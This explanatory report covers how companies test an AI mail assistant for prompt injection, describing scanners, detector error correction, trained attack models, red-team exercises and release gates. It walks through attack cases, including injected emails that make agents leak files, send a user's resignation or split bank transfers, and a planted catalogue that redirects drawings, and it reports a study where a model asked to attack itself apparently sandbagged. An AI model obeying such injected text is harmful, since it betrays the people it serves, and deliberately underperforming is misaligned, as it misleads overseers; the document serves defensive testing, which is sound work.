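The row on hidden injections matters most for the mail assistant, and the default detectors did nearly as well there as Grok-4.1. Both did badly on controversial topics, which may mean that the category lacked a clear enough definition of success.

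GPT-5.2 was also an imperfect reference. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies and agreed with it on 93%. It may also share some of Grok-4.1's mistakes, since both are language models judging success by similar instructions, which would make Grok-4.1 look more accurate than it is. Errors in the reference would not erase a gap as large as 2% against 94%, but they might erase a gap of two points.

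The paper's summary states that reported success rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the evaluator. This figure is an estimate of how far a rate could move, not an observed change of 33 percentage points. The researchers took the share of replies on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed, then added it to and subtracted it from Grok-4.1's rate. The rate would move that far only if all the disagreements went in the same direction. For example, if one detector flags replies 1 to 40 out of 100 and another flags replies 21 to 60, they disagree on 40 replies, yet both report a success rate of 40%. The disagreements matter even when the rates match, because engineers using the two detectors would set out to fix different attacks.

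Using Grok-4.1 in place of the few default detectors with the most to gain raised agreement with GPT-5.2 from 72% to 82% and added 15 cents to a scan that cost about $15. Replacing every default detector added $5.25, but agreement peaked after 17 replacements because some of the simple rules were better than Grok-4.1. Hidden injections accounted for the largest part of the extra cost because their prompts are long, yet a model-based detector would gain the engineering company only two points in that category.

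### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Anyone who knows how often a detector errs can correct the success rate it reports. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of successful attacks that the detector flags. *Specificity* (Sp) is the share of failed attacks that it correctly leaves alone. If the true success rate is p, the detector flags a share Se of the successes and a share 1 − Sp of the failures, so the observed rate q is

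q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

as long as Se and Sp add up to more than 1, meaning that the detector does better than chance.

Suppose the engineering company makes 1,000 attempts to inject instructions by email, 2% of them succeed, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The detector flags 18 of the 20 successful attacks and wrongly flags 49 (5%) of the 980 failed ones. The report shows 67 alarms and a success rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. The detector judged about 95% of the replies correctly, but almost three quarters of its alarms are false because failed attacks far outnumber successful ones.

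The formula recovers the true rate: (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%. But when successes are rare, the result depends heavily on the assumed specificity. With the same 67 alarms, the engineers would get a rate of 4.3% if they assumed 97%, and an impossible negative rate if they assumed 93%. Labelling a few replies by hand is not enough to estimate specificity this precisely. Ten false alarms among 200 failed attacks give an estimated specificity of 95%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%.

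With only 67 alarms, the engineers would do better to read them all. They would discard the 49 false ones and divide the remaining 18 by the sensitivity, which gives 20 successes, or 2%. They would not need the specificity, but they would still have to estimate the sensitivity by reading some of the replies the detector did not flag.

They could also choose a failure that is easier to detect. The test plan for the mail assistant includes a dummy file containing a unique phrase. A program can search the sending tool's log for that phrase, which will almost never appear there by accident, so specificity is close to 100%. Sensitivity may be lower, because the search could miss a leak if the assistant translated or summarised the file before sending it.

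garak now does part of this correction. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* page explains how its maintainers compare detectors with labelled replies and publish their *precision* (the share of alarms that are real) and *recall* (another name for sensitivity). They have not evaluated every detector. Where sensitivity and specificity are known, garak takes them into account in the confidence interval around a success rate, and otherwise it assumes a perfect detector. In the example, that assumption would produce an interval of roughly 5% to 8%, which excludes the true rate of 2%. More attempts would only make the interval narrower around the wrong number.

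A model update can also change the detector's errors. If the new model refuses in different words, a keyword rule may count its refusals as successful attacks, and the measured success rate may rise even though the assistant is no easier to attack. Before comparing the two versions, a person should label a sample of replies from each.

### How attack libraries go stale

Once an attack is published, a developer can train a model to refuse it, or an application's owner can filter its wording. A scanner that keeps sending the same text will then record fewer successes. But attackers reword the attack or switch to others, so a falling success rate on an old set of probes may mean only that the system has become better at resisting old attacks.

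garak's maintainers keep adding and changing probes, which creates a problem for anyone following a score over time. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* page warns that no garak score is stable, that the same system will most likely score worse on a newer version of the scanner, and that users should compare results only from the same version and configuration. The engineering company could keep one old version to follow changes in the assistant and run the newest version as well to look for current attacks. Other suppliers also extend the library. 0DIN's *Probes* page, for example, offers packs of recently disclosed jailbreaks for garak.

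In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this work with two agents. One searches an academic database for recent papers on jailbreaks and scores each paper's method for novelty and reported success. It proposes attacks based on the highest-scoring papers, sometimes combining ideas from several, and writes each attack as a Python program. It then tests the program on part of HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. If fewer than 30% of attempts succeed, the agent revises the program before adding it to a library of attacks. The other agent uses the library to attack a target and records which combinations of attacks have worked, so it can choose better ones next time.

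The researchers started the library with four human-designed attacks, and the system added eight. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the human-designed attacks alone succeeded on 75% of HarmBench requests, the eight added attacks alone on 78%, and the full library on 82% (the paper's text gives 86% for the full library, but both its results tables give 82%). By the tables' figure, adding the new attacks raised the success rate by only 7 percentage points. Against Claude-3.5-Sonnet, the full system reached 28%, twice the rate of the best competing method. Against GPT-4o it reached 69%, below the 76% reached by an earlier system, AutoDAN-Turbo.

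All of these models date from 2024, and a language model judged whether the attacks succeeded, so the detector problem applies here too. The system can also cover an attack only after somebody publishes it, and criminals have little reason to publish a method that works.

The 30% threshold makes sense for finding attacks that reliably produce harmful text, but it is a further concern for the mail assistant because a stranger can send hundreds of emails. An attack that works 2% of the time could then succeed despite falling far below the threshold. The experiments also tested only the text that models wrote, and Zhou and colleagues leave attacks on agents to future work. Somebody at the company would still have to turn a new jailbreak into a message that makes the assistant search for a file and send it.

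### Ordinary flaws that prompts will not reveal

The mail assistant also includes ordinary software, probably including a third-party PDF library for reading attachments. If a flaw in that library lets a malicious file run code, an attacker can take over the server before the model processes any text. A scanner that sends prompts and reads replies will not detect the flaw, but a *dependency scanner* can, by comparing the names and versions of the application's libraries with public lists of known flaws.

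Other mistakes may be in the company's own code. For example, the search tool might look up files with an administrator's account instead of the employee's. The assistant would then find confidential files for anyone who asked, and a probe that looks for forbidden content would probably not flag the reply. Code review or a program that analyses source code is more likely to catch this mistake.

Companies that download a model instead of renting one should also scan its files. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when the model loads, so a malicious file can do damage before anyone types a prompt. Formats that store only numbers avoid this danger.

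The scanners themselves need the same checks. Most users install garak from PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. PyPI's page for garak warns that the repository does not audit packages and cannot guarantee their security. Version 0.18.0 has no provenance record, which would let users verify where the files came from. The missing record is not evidence of tampering, but scanners often hold passwords for the systems they test, which makes them useful targets for attackers. A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, checks agents and AI infrastructure for known flaws. Agent Security Index warns users not to expose A.I.G's web interface to the internet because it has no authentication.

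### What a clean scan shows

A scan can find no vulnerabilities because its prompts never reached the assistant. If an expired password makes the application answer every prompt with an error message, a detector looking for harmful content may pass every reply. garak separately counts replies that it cannot score, but a detector can still score an error message because it is text. Before trusting a scan that finds nothing, the engineers could run it on a weakened copy of the assistant that is instructed to obey anything in an email. If that scan also finds nothing, the test is faulty.

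Suppose the test works and 1,000 attempts produce no alarms, with a detector that catches 90% of successes. If the attempts are independent, their average success rate is probably below about 0.33%. This is useful evidence that the known attacks, as a group, rarely succeed. But the 1,000 attempts may be 200 prompts that garak sent five times each, and five failures are weak evidence about any one prompt. A prompt that works 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing five times in a row (0.55^5). The average also matters less to an attacker who can find the best prompt and keep using it. The engineers can reduce the risk of missing such a prompt by running many more attempts with the prompts that came closest to succeeding.

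The result holds only until the model or the assistant changes, and it leaves out many multi-step attacks. A clean scan would give the engineering company reason to believe that a stranger who copies a known injection into an email will usually fail. It would not justify letting the assistant keep sending confidential files outside the company without an employee's approval.

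## What do red teams find that scanners miss?

A clean scan is evidence that a model resists known attacks, but an attacker can revise an attack that fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this makes using AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent handles email, messages, travel or banking, and an attacker controls some of the text it reads. AgentDojo's fixed attack template never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. A program that kept rewriting its attack based on the results succeeded in 75% of the scenarios when allowed up to 800 tries, and half of those successes came within 58 tries.

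The researchers did not notice any completely new strategies among these attacks, so the program's advantage came from finding a wording that worked. Red teams also find combinations of flaws, and harms that nobody has written a test for.

### From scope to report

An exercise starts with a written scope that names the system, the kind of attacker the team will imitate, and the goal. The engineering company might ask its red team to act as a stranger who knows the employees' addresses and try to get a confidential design out of the company within two weeks. The scope would cover the whole assistant, not only the rented model.

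*Rules of engagement* limit how the team may pursue the goal. The company could require test accounts and dummy designs, forbid messages to real customers, and name someone who can stop the exercise at any hour. A tester who finds a real salary file would record its location and leave it alone.

The company also has to decide how much to tell the team. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers details of every defence, even though a real outsider cannot read the assistant's standing instructions. Security engineers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret gets out. Sharing the details also saves time, which matters because the team may have two weeks where an attacker may have a year.

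The testers then try something, read the reply and the tool log, and decide what to try next. They can drop their goal when they discover a worse possibility, or decide that a behaviour nobody had listed is a failure. Someone running a scanner chooses the goals and detectors beforehand, and the goal stays the same even when a probe adapts its wording.

For example, Microsoft's red team asked what a scammer could do with a highly persuasive model. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how the testers jailbroke a model, gave it advice on persuasion, and connected it to software that recognises and produces speech. The resulting automated system could talk a victim through a scam, though the test did not show how many people it would fool. A scanner could not have started from that question, because somebody first had to imagine the scam and build the rest of the system.

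The final report records each finding so that someone else can reproduce it. Microsoft's case studies use the team's ontology for this, and a report should also give the model's version and the number of successes and attempts. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Testers who look for harmful content must also read or view a lot of it, so Bullwinkel and colleagues say teams need mental health support and ways to step away.

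### Microsoft's 80 operations

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. In 2021 it mainly tested application security. It has since focused more on harmful content, while still looking for stolen data, leaked passwords and ways to run an attacker's code.

One of the team's main lessons is that simple attacks often work as well as mathematical optimisation, and sometimes better. A *gradient-based* attack calculates how small changes to an input would alter the model's output, then uses the result to adjust the input towards the attacker's goal. This takes a lot of computing and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give. It also targets only the model, whereas the most effective attacks on a product often exploit weaknesses in several components. In one simple attack, the testers wrote requests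 for help with illegal activities as text on a picture. The image-reading model often complied, although it usually refused the same kind of request when it was typed.

This lesson comes from experience, not a controlled comparison. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often miss unnatural but highly effective inputs that optimisation finds. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, although theirs succeeded 96% of the time against one defence. Microsoft's advice suits the engineering company, whose attackers have no access to the rented model's weights. A company that publishes its model's weights should test both kinds of attack.

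The best example of what a scanner would miss is an operation in which testers stole users' private data. They wrote all their prompt injections by hand. The first ones, in a language that is rare in training data, revealed the application's internal functions. The testers then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract the data.

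A scanner with all these techniques in its library might still have missed the theft. A detector for harmful content would not flag a function name, and many applications routinely write scripts. Writing the injection that produced the script required first learning which functions existed.

*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) gives another example, from AgentDojo's simulated bank. A user asked an agent to pay a bill, and instructions hidden in the bill made the agent look up scheduled payments and then make two transfers. Together the transfers achieved the attacker's goal, but each was within the limit for a single transaction, so a safeguard that checked only the size of each transfer would have allowed both.

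### Training a model to attack

A red team can hand part of its search to another language model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack model that the company trained against its own browser agent. The attack model proposes text to inject and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on that text and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attack model uses the record to revise the text, and repeats this several times before choosing a final version. *Reinforcement learning* rewards the model for successful attacks, which makes it more likely to write similar ones.

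In one of the resulting attacks, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a malicious email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says its attack model also used strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. The attack model could read reasoning that OpenAI hides from outsiders, so it probably finds flaws faster than a real attacker would.

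OpenAI observed that earlier automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied reinforcement learning to this problem for both jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, explain in detail why strong defences make training difficult. Their attack model sees the user's task, the document it may tamper with and the attacker's goal. It writes a group of injections, each of which earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A standard training method, GRPO, then scores each injection against the rest of its group:

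A = (r − m) / s

Here, r is the injection's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. A tiny constant added to s prevents division by zero. Training makes injections with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If every injection in the group fails, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

If one injection in ten succeeds, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the success has a normalised score of 3 and each failure has a score of −0.33. The nine failures together count as much as the success, although a failure gives little information about what would work. The attack model may also start repeating the few phrasings that happened to succeed and stop exploring before it finds a better strategy.

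PISmith changes the training in two ways. It rewards variety whenever the model's output becomes too uniform, and does so more strongly while successes are rare. It also multiplies the score of each success by

1 + (g − 1)(t − m) / t

whenever the average reward m is below a threshold t, where g is the largest multiplier allowed. With g = 5 and a threshold of 0.5, the success in the example would count 4.2 times as much, raising its score from 3 to 12.6. The multiplier shrinks to 1 as successes become common.

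The researchers trained a small attack model, Qwen3-4B, on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset. They then tested it on 13 benchmarks, whose tasks included answering questions, searching documents and summarising long reports. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The table gives averages over all 13.

| Attack method | Success per attempt | Cases with at least one success in ten attempts |
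|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 4–7% | Not reported |
| Search by an untrained attack model | 11–21% | Not reported |
| Standard GRPO | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer, an earlier trained attacker | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% (rounded) |

PISmith's success rate per attempt fell to 9% without the reward for variety and to 57% without the extra weight on successes. A language model judged whether the attacks succeeded, so the rates depend partly on its accuracy, but its mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap between 7% and 87%.

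AgentDojo is a harder test because the agent has to choose the right tool and fill in details such as the recipient's address, and a program checks what actually happened. PISmith succeeded in 62% of attempts against GPT-4o-mini, 64% against GPT-4.1-nano and 24% against GPT-5-nano. Broader training raised the GPT-5-nano rate to 52%, so the lower rate was partly due to the attacker's inadequate training. These results include the office tasks that PISmith trained on, which may inflate its success rates, and all three targets are small models that newer ones outperform.

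PISmith doesn't require access to the target's weights, but it does require the target's responses to many attacks during training. A stranger who emails the engineering company may never see a response, but could still rent the same model, build an imitation of the assistant and practise on that. The company's own red team has an easier job because it can practise on a copy of the real assistant.

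Attackers can also learn from rare successes if partial ones earn credit. Zhu and Yang score an attack by how many of the harmful steps the agent completes in order. In the bank example, an agent that looks up the payments and makes one of the two transfers would score two thirds, while a pass-or-fail test would give it zero. An attacker trained on these scores had a success rate of 77.1% on workplace-chat tasks, compared with 58.3% for the best competing automated method. The test used a small target model and only 16 pairs of tasks and attack goals, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

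### Asking the target why an attack failed

Automated attackers often alternate between two jobs, working out why the last attack failed and writing the next one. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, tested whether the agent under attack should do either job itself. Their main results cover agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 that performed simulated tasks in telecoms, customer management, office workflows and coding. The same underlying model did both jobs in every arrangement, either in the session under attack or in a separate one.

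With a separate critic and a separate attacker, 57.3% of attacks succeeded. Letting the target explain why an attack failed raised this to 63.2%. The gain was larger for indirect injections (7.4 percentage points) than for harmful requests from the user (2.9 points), perhaps because an injection can fail at many points that can't be seen in the final reply. The target still has the documents, tool results and, in some systems, reasoning that led to its decision. In a further test, removing the reasoning made later attacks succeed 6 to 17 points less often.

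When the target also had to write the next attack, success fell to 46.2%. Much of the fall came from refusals, which rose from 13.9% of tasks to 47.8%. But one of the GPT-5.1 set-ups refused only 3.6% of tasks, and its success rate against harmful user requests still dropped from 85.5% to 60.6%. The researchers say this pattern is consistent with *sandbagging*, or deliberately weak work, but they don't claim to know the model's motive.

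The 17-point fall is more convincing than the 6-point gain. The paper gives neither the number of attempts allowed per task nor margins of error. Its detailed results for direct attacks on office workflows also repeat the telecoms figures in category after category, which looks like a copying error. Even so, the paper identifies a serious risk in automated red-teaming. If the attack model refuses or does poor work, few attacks succeed and the target looks safer than it is.

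### People and automation

Studies that compare people with automated attackers disagree about which is better. Nasr and colleagues held a public contest with more than 500 participants and compared the results with those of their search program on 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of the scenarios. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had one run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them scored 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two scored lower than the program.

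*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 hacking challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. However, users working by hand were often faster on challenges that needed a creative idea.

However, users chose whether to automate, and those who can write an attack script may simply be better attackers. The classification also makes automation look better. The researchers' initial rules labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so people who gave up quickly made manual attacks look less effective. Persistence probably explains part of the gap, though it is also one of the main reasons to automate.

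In a test on GPT-5.1, the trained attack model in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The best automated attackers may now be a better choice than humans for finding wording that achieves a stated goal.

People still have to choose the goal and judge the result. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models can recognise hate speech but are less reliable at judging answers about medicine, cybersecurity or dangerous weapons, so Microsoft's team asked specialists to assess those answers. It also worked with psychologists and doctors on how a chatbot should respond to someone in distress. People had to agree on what counted as a harmful response before any detector could be used to identify one.

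Knowledge of the business also matters. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, argue that a bank's chatbot needs probes about banking, because a success rate on unrelated prompts can be misleading. At the engineering company, an employee would know that engineers regularly send drawings to outside contractors. A general attack model would have this information only if someone supplied it or the model found it.

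Dheekonda and colleagues make the boldest claim for automation in their May 2026 paper, subtitled "From Weeks to Hours". A person describes in ordinary language what to test, and an agent chooses the attacks, runs them and writes the report. In about three hours, the system made 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model, aimed at 68 harmful goals. Their employer, Dreadnode, which also employed Mulla and colleagues, sells the system.

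The paper reports a success rate of 85%, which matches 573 "findings" from 674 attacks. But it classifies 401 of the attacks as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial and 253 as refusals, so at least 152 of the findings must have been refusals. Full jailbreaks made up only 59.5% of the attacks.

The time saving is plausible for assembling and running attacks. However, the researchers did not time a human team on the same job or compare the agent's choices with an expert's, and they say a full assessment would take days. Their case study used a ready-made list of goals against a bare model. This makes the study more like a large adaptive scan than Microsoft's test, in which the testers had to discover how an application worked to steal private data.

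### A chain of small failures

The engineering company's red team might notice that employees often ask the assistant to answer routine enquiries. A tester could then pose as a supplier and email an employee to ask who handles parts for a machine shown on the company's website. The assistant might search the shared documents and leak an engineer's name, the project's internal name and the identity of the contractor that makes the parts in its reply.

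The testers then send that engineer a parts catalogue. It repeats the project's name so that searches will find it, and includes a notice that the contractor has a new address for drawings. Under the rules of engagement, an employee who knows about the exercise saves the catalogue in the shared documents. Later, another employee asks the assistant to send the latest drawing to the contractor. The assistant searches for the contractor's address, finds the false one and sends a dummy design to the testers.

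A scanner that tested each step separately would probably report nothing. The reply to the supplier contains no confidential file. The catalogue contains a false statement of a kind that also fools people, but no command to the model. The log shows the assistant sending a drawing because an employee asked it to. A search for the dummy file's unique phrase would reveal the leak only if somebody had already thought of the whole chain and set it up.

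The testers repeat the steps to measure how often they work. Suppose the assistant reveals the project details in 12 of 20 trials, and uses the false address in 9 of 30 trials once the catalogue is in place. If these rates are independent, the chain works 18% of the time (0.6 × 0.3), provided that the engineer saves the catalogue and somebody later asks to send a drawing. The testers cannot learn from this how often a real engineer would save it. If one in five did, the chain would work 3.6% of the time, and an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would still have about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once.

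The rule proposed in the threat model would have stopped the final message, because the employee typed the contractor's name and not its address. The rule would also block legitimate requests worded the same way, so the red team should report that too.

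## In what order are the three done, and what starts a new round?

The usual order is to write a threat model, scan for known attacks, run a red-team exercise, repair the flaws, test again and correct the threat model. The threat model comes first because it gives the scan entry points to attack and a definition of failure. Scanning comes before red-teaming because a scan takes little effort, while Microsoft describes expert red teamers as a limited resource.

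Suppose the engineering company hires two testers for two weeks, and copying a well-known injection into an email is enough to extract a design. The testers reach their goal on the first morning. They can keep looking, but many of their later findings will rely on a weakness that the engineers are about to remove. If the engineers scan first and repair what they find, the testers can spend the two weeks on the repaired version, which is the one attackers will face. The engineers therefore make repairs twice, after the scan and after the red-teaming. They retest each time because a repair can fail or break something else.

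The engineers return to the threat model at the end because testing shows where it was wrong. They had listed instructions in a shared document as a threat, but the red team's supplier catalogue contained a false address and no instructions. The next version should also list false information in shared documents as a threat.

OWASP's *AI security testing* adds a step before the first attack: testers confirm that each control works under normal conditions. Otherwise they cannot tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked. At the engineering company, someone could call the sending tool directly, without the model, and ask it to send a confidential file to a forbidden address. If the tool sends it, the engineers have found a missing control without needing a red team. For planted documents, OWASP similarly recommends checking first that a search returns the document, and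 only then whether the model follows the instructions in it. If the attack fails, testers know which step stopped it.

### When a different order makes sense

Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends a round of manual red-teaming before any systematic measurement. The testers, who include ordinary users with no hostile intent, explore freely and write a list of harms with definitions and examples. The list guides later rounds. A scan cannot come first here because nobody yet knows which harms its detectors should cover.

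This order suits a new kind of product, and harms such as hate speech or the glorification of violence, which are the guide's main subject. Other harms, such as that from a stolen design, are clear before anyone tests. Even open-ended testing usually starts from some idea of the threat. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Red Teaming* (2023), OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022. It first guessed which areas carried the highest risk, then tested those and adjusted over several rounds. A team with a new product could similarly write a one-page threat model and explore for a day or two, then write the full version and follow the usual order.

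Red teams also use scanning tools. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's products became too numerous and varied to test entirely by hand. In Dark Reading's *How to Red Team GenAI*, Microsoft explains that a tester supplies harmful prompts, and PyRIT generates more from them and helps find areas that need an expert's attention. At the engineering company, a tester who discovered the false-address trick by hand could have a program write 200 versions of the catalogue and measure which ones work. The company would still need the earlier scan to remove known flaws before the experts arrive.

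The three could also run at the same time. Dehghantanha calls for continuous automated red-teaming inside the software build process, with failures feeding back into training, policies and the formats that tools accept. This should find new problems sooner than waiting for the next exercise. But Dehghantanha lists open problems, including how to measure real progress while the model and its defences keep changing.

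Human testers have this problem too. The red team's attack chain took several emails and depended on waiting for an employee to make the right request. If the engineers changed the standing instructions halfway through, nobody would know whether a step had failed because of a better defence or bad luck. A sensible compromise is to run automated attacks all the time and freeze one version for people to attack.

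Nobody appears to have compared these orders in an experiment. *Red Teaming for Gen AI Harms*, a paper from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, finds no single formula for red-teaming, which organisations may do once or at several points. The argument for scanning first is therefore based on cost, and is strongest where there are many known attacks and a program can detect the harm.

### Four published processes

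*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and OWASP both set out testing steps in order. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a broader process for governing agents from design to live use. Microsoft described its Secure Development Lifecycle for AI in February 2026.

| Stage | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | OWASP | Khan and colleagues | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's abilities and goals | Scope, then the system, then its threats | A register linking each of the agent's abilities to a risk | Security staff and engineers work on it together |
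| Known attacks | A model generates attacks in bulk; scanners supply others | Testers write attack scenarios and run them by hand or automatically | 50 to 100 test scenarios before release | No set step |
| Open-ended red-teaming | Human experts, after the automated attacks | Part of the same testing stage | Continuous, against the live agent | No set step |
| Repair and retest | Attacks become regression tests | Repair, estimate the remaining risk, retest | New attacks join the test scenarios | Engineers test mitigations in real workloads |
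| New round | Model updates, new tools, changed prompts | Regularly, at least before deployment | Red-team findings, incidents and live monitoring | Research and incidents lead to new rules |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* follows the usual order most closely and adds a useful review after human red-teaming, in which reviewers read the complete record of tool calls, memory use and messages between agents. They might notice that the assistant searched for a confidential file on an attacker's instructions, even though it never sent the file. But regression tests come next, with no separate repair step, so a company that follows this process should add OWASP's.

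Khan and colleagues describe the most detailed feedback loop. The red team's new attacks become tests, while incidents and unusual behaviour in live use lead to changes in the agent's logic, policy rules and guardrails. The loop's weakness is that the red team attacks the agent once it is deployed, while testing before release relies on prepared scenarios. So the engineering company would discover its first unfamiliar attacks after employees had begun to depend on the assistant.

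Microsoft's lifecycle has six pillars: research, policy, standards, enablement (giving teams tools and training), collaboration between disciplines, and continuous improvement. These help keep security rules current, but they don't establish when to run a scan. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) doesn't set a fixed order either. It divides the work into evaluating the model, testing the implementation, assessing the infrastructure and analysing behaviour in live use, so it is useful for checking whether a test plan has left out part of the system.

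All of these are recommendations or descriptions of practice, without measurements of how well the process works. Khan and colleagues include a validation plan, with measures such as the share of injections blocked, but report no results.

### A release gate tested in practice

A *release gate* is a check that decides whether a new version may go live. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, tried one on a marketing assistant that was still in development. Whenever developers merged a code change, a program ran the assistant through a set of test conversations, some of them hostile. The set grew from 59 conversations to 133. The program scored task success, memory of the conversation, speed, safety and citation of sources. A version passed if it met all five thresholds. The gate rejected it if any score missed its threshold by a wide margin, and a person decided when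 the miss was smaller.

In 38 runs over four weeks, the gate passed 36 and rejected two. The rejections came in the first two runs, when the assistant cited sources in only half of the answers that needed them. Ordinary software tests would have let both through. The largest set of tests took about 13 minutes, so it is fast enough to run on every change.

We can learn little about security from these results. No version failed on safety, and removing the safety score would not have changed any decision. The threshold was 95%, and the score was exactly 97% in 20 of the 38 runs, so the same failures may have passed the gate repeatedly. A 95% threshold would also be far too low for the mail assistant, because a stranger could keep sending malicious emails until one worked.

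Maiorano's gate compares each score directly with its threshold, although chance alone can move a score across that threshold. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a gate that accounts for this. It deploys a version if the tests pass and cover enough of the system, blocks it if they fail, and sends it for manual review if the results are inconclusive or coverage is too low.

Suppose the company will accept a version that tries to send out the dummy design in fewer than 1% of attacks, and it tests a version with 300 independent attacks. If none succeeds, the engineers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. If seven or more succeed, they can be at least as confident that it is above 1%. One to six successes are inconclusive, and a person has to decide or order more attacks.

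A rule that ordinary code enforces needs no such allowance. If the sending tool accepts an address it is meant to reject, even once, the code is wrong and the release should wait.

### What should start a new round?

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives three reasons why a single approval is not enough: providers release new models, organisations adjust their prompts, and document collections change. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* states that a change to the system's standing instructions means repeating red-team exercises. Taken literally, this would require an exercise whenever somebody corrected a typing error. It seems better to match the work to the change:

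- A new model version can alter every earlier result, so the engineers repeat the full scan and all past attacks, then give the red team a few days.
- A new tool sends them back to the threat model, because it can cause harms that no existing test covers.
- A new data source, such as customer complaints, is a new entry point, and the engineers repeat the injections through it.
- New standing instructions call for a scan, followed by red-teaming if the results move or if the change affects what the assistant may do.
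- A newly published attack needs a test even if nothing in the assistant has changed.
- An incident starts with an investigation, which should lead to a corrected threat model and a new regression test.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that providers update many leading models silently, so the company's engineers need a test that runs even when nothing seems to have changed. They could send the same 200 injections every night and count how often the model follows any part of them, for example by starting a search. Partial obedience is more common than a complete leak, so counting it will reveal a change sooner.

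If the usual rate is 2%, the engineers expect four cases a night. An alarm at ten or more would go off by chance about once in 130 nights. If a silent update tripled the rate to 6%, the alarm would have about a 77% chance of going off on the first night and about a 95% chance of going off within two nights. These figures assume the attempts are independent.

### Learning from live use

After red-teaming, the company can run the new version in *shadow mode*, where it reads real inputs but software blocks its actions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) places this stage after red-teaming and recommends using the records to create realistic regression tests. The new mail assistant would draft messages alongside the current one but send none of them. A week of this would show how employees phrase their requests, but probably few attacks, because most weeks contain none. The company could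 then release the new version to a small group, with conditions for stopping agreed in advance.

Finding attacks in live use depends on the logs. The company already records every use of a tool, but the record of the red team's false-address attack would look normal to an investigator who could not see that the address came from a supplier's catalogue.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend recording which documents the system retrieved, the model's version, the details passed to each tool, the decisions of policy checks and any human approvals. An investigator could then find every other task in which the assistant had retrieved the same catalogue. Khan and colleagues would also log the agent's goals and plans and raise an alarm when these drift from the task. Their example is a medical agent that moves from summarising one patient's record to querying the whole database. The tool records are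 stronger evidence, since a model's account of its own plan can be wrong. OWASP also wants testers to check that an agent under attack cannot alter or suppress its logs.

For the mail assistant, a useful alert would flag messages to outside addresses that the employee did not type and had never written to before. Many of these messages would be harmless. When an investigator confirms that one was part of an attack, the method goes into the threat model and the scan, even if the attack did no damage.

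These logs create a serious privacy risk. At 8,000 tasks a day, the company would collect about two million records in a working year. They would include employees' salaries and medical appointments, and messages from outsiders who may not know the company keeps them. Anyone who stole the logs would have, in one place, what the assistant handles across 400 inboxes. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend collecting less, limiting access, setting deletion dates and removing sensitive details. They also suggest logging a *hash* of each prompt, a short fingerprint computed from its text. This lets investigators find exact copies of a known malicious prompt without storing anyone's mail. But changing one character produces a different hash, and investigators can't recover the text of a new attack from its hash alone.

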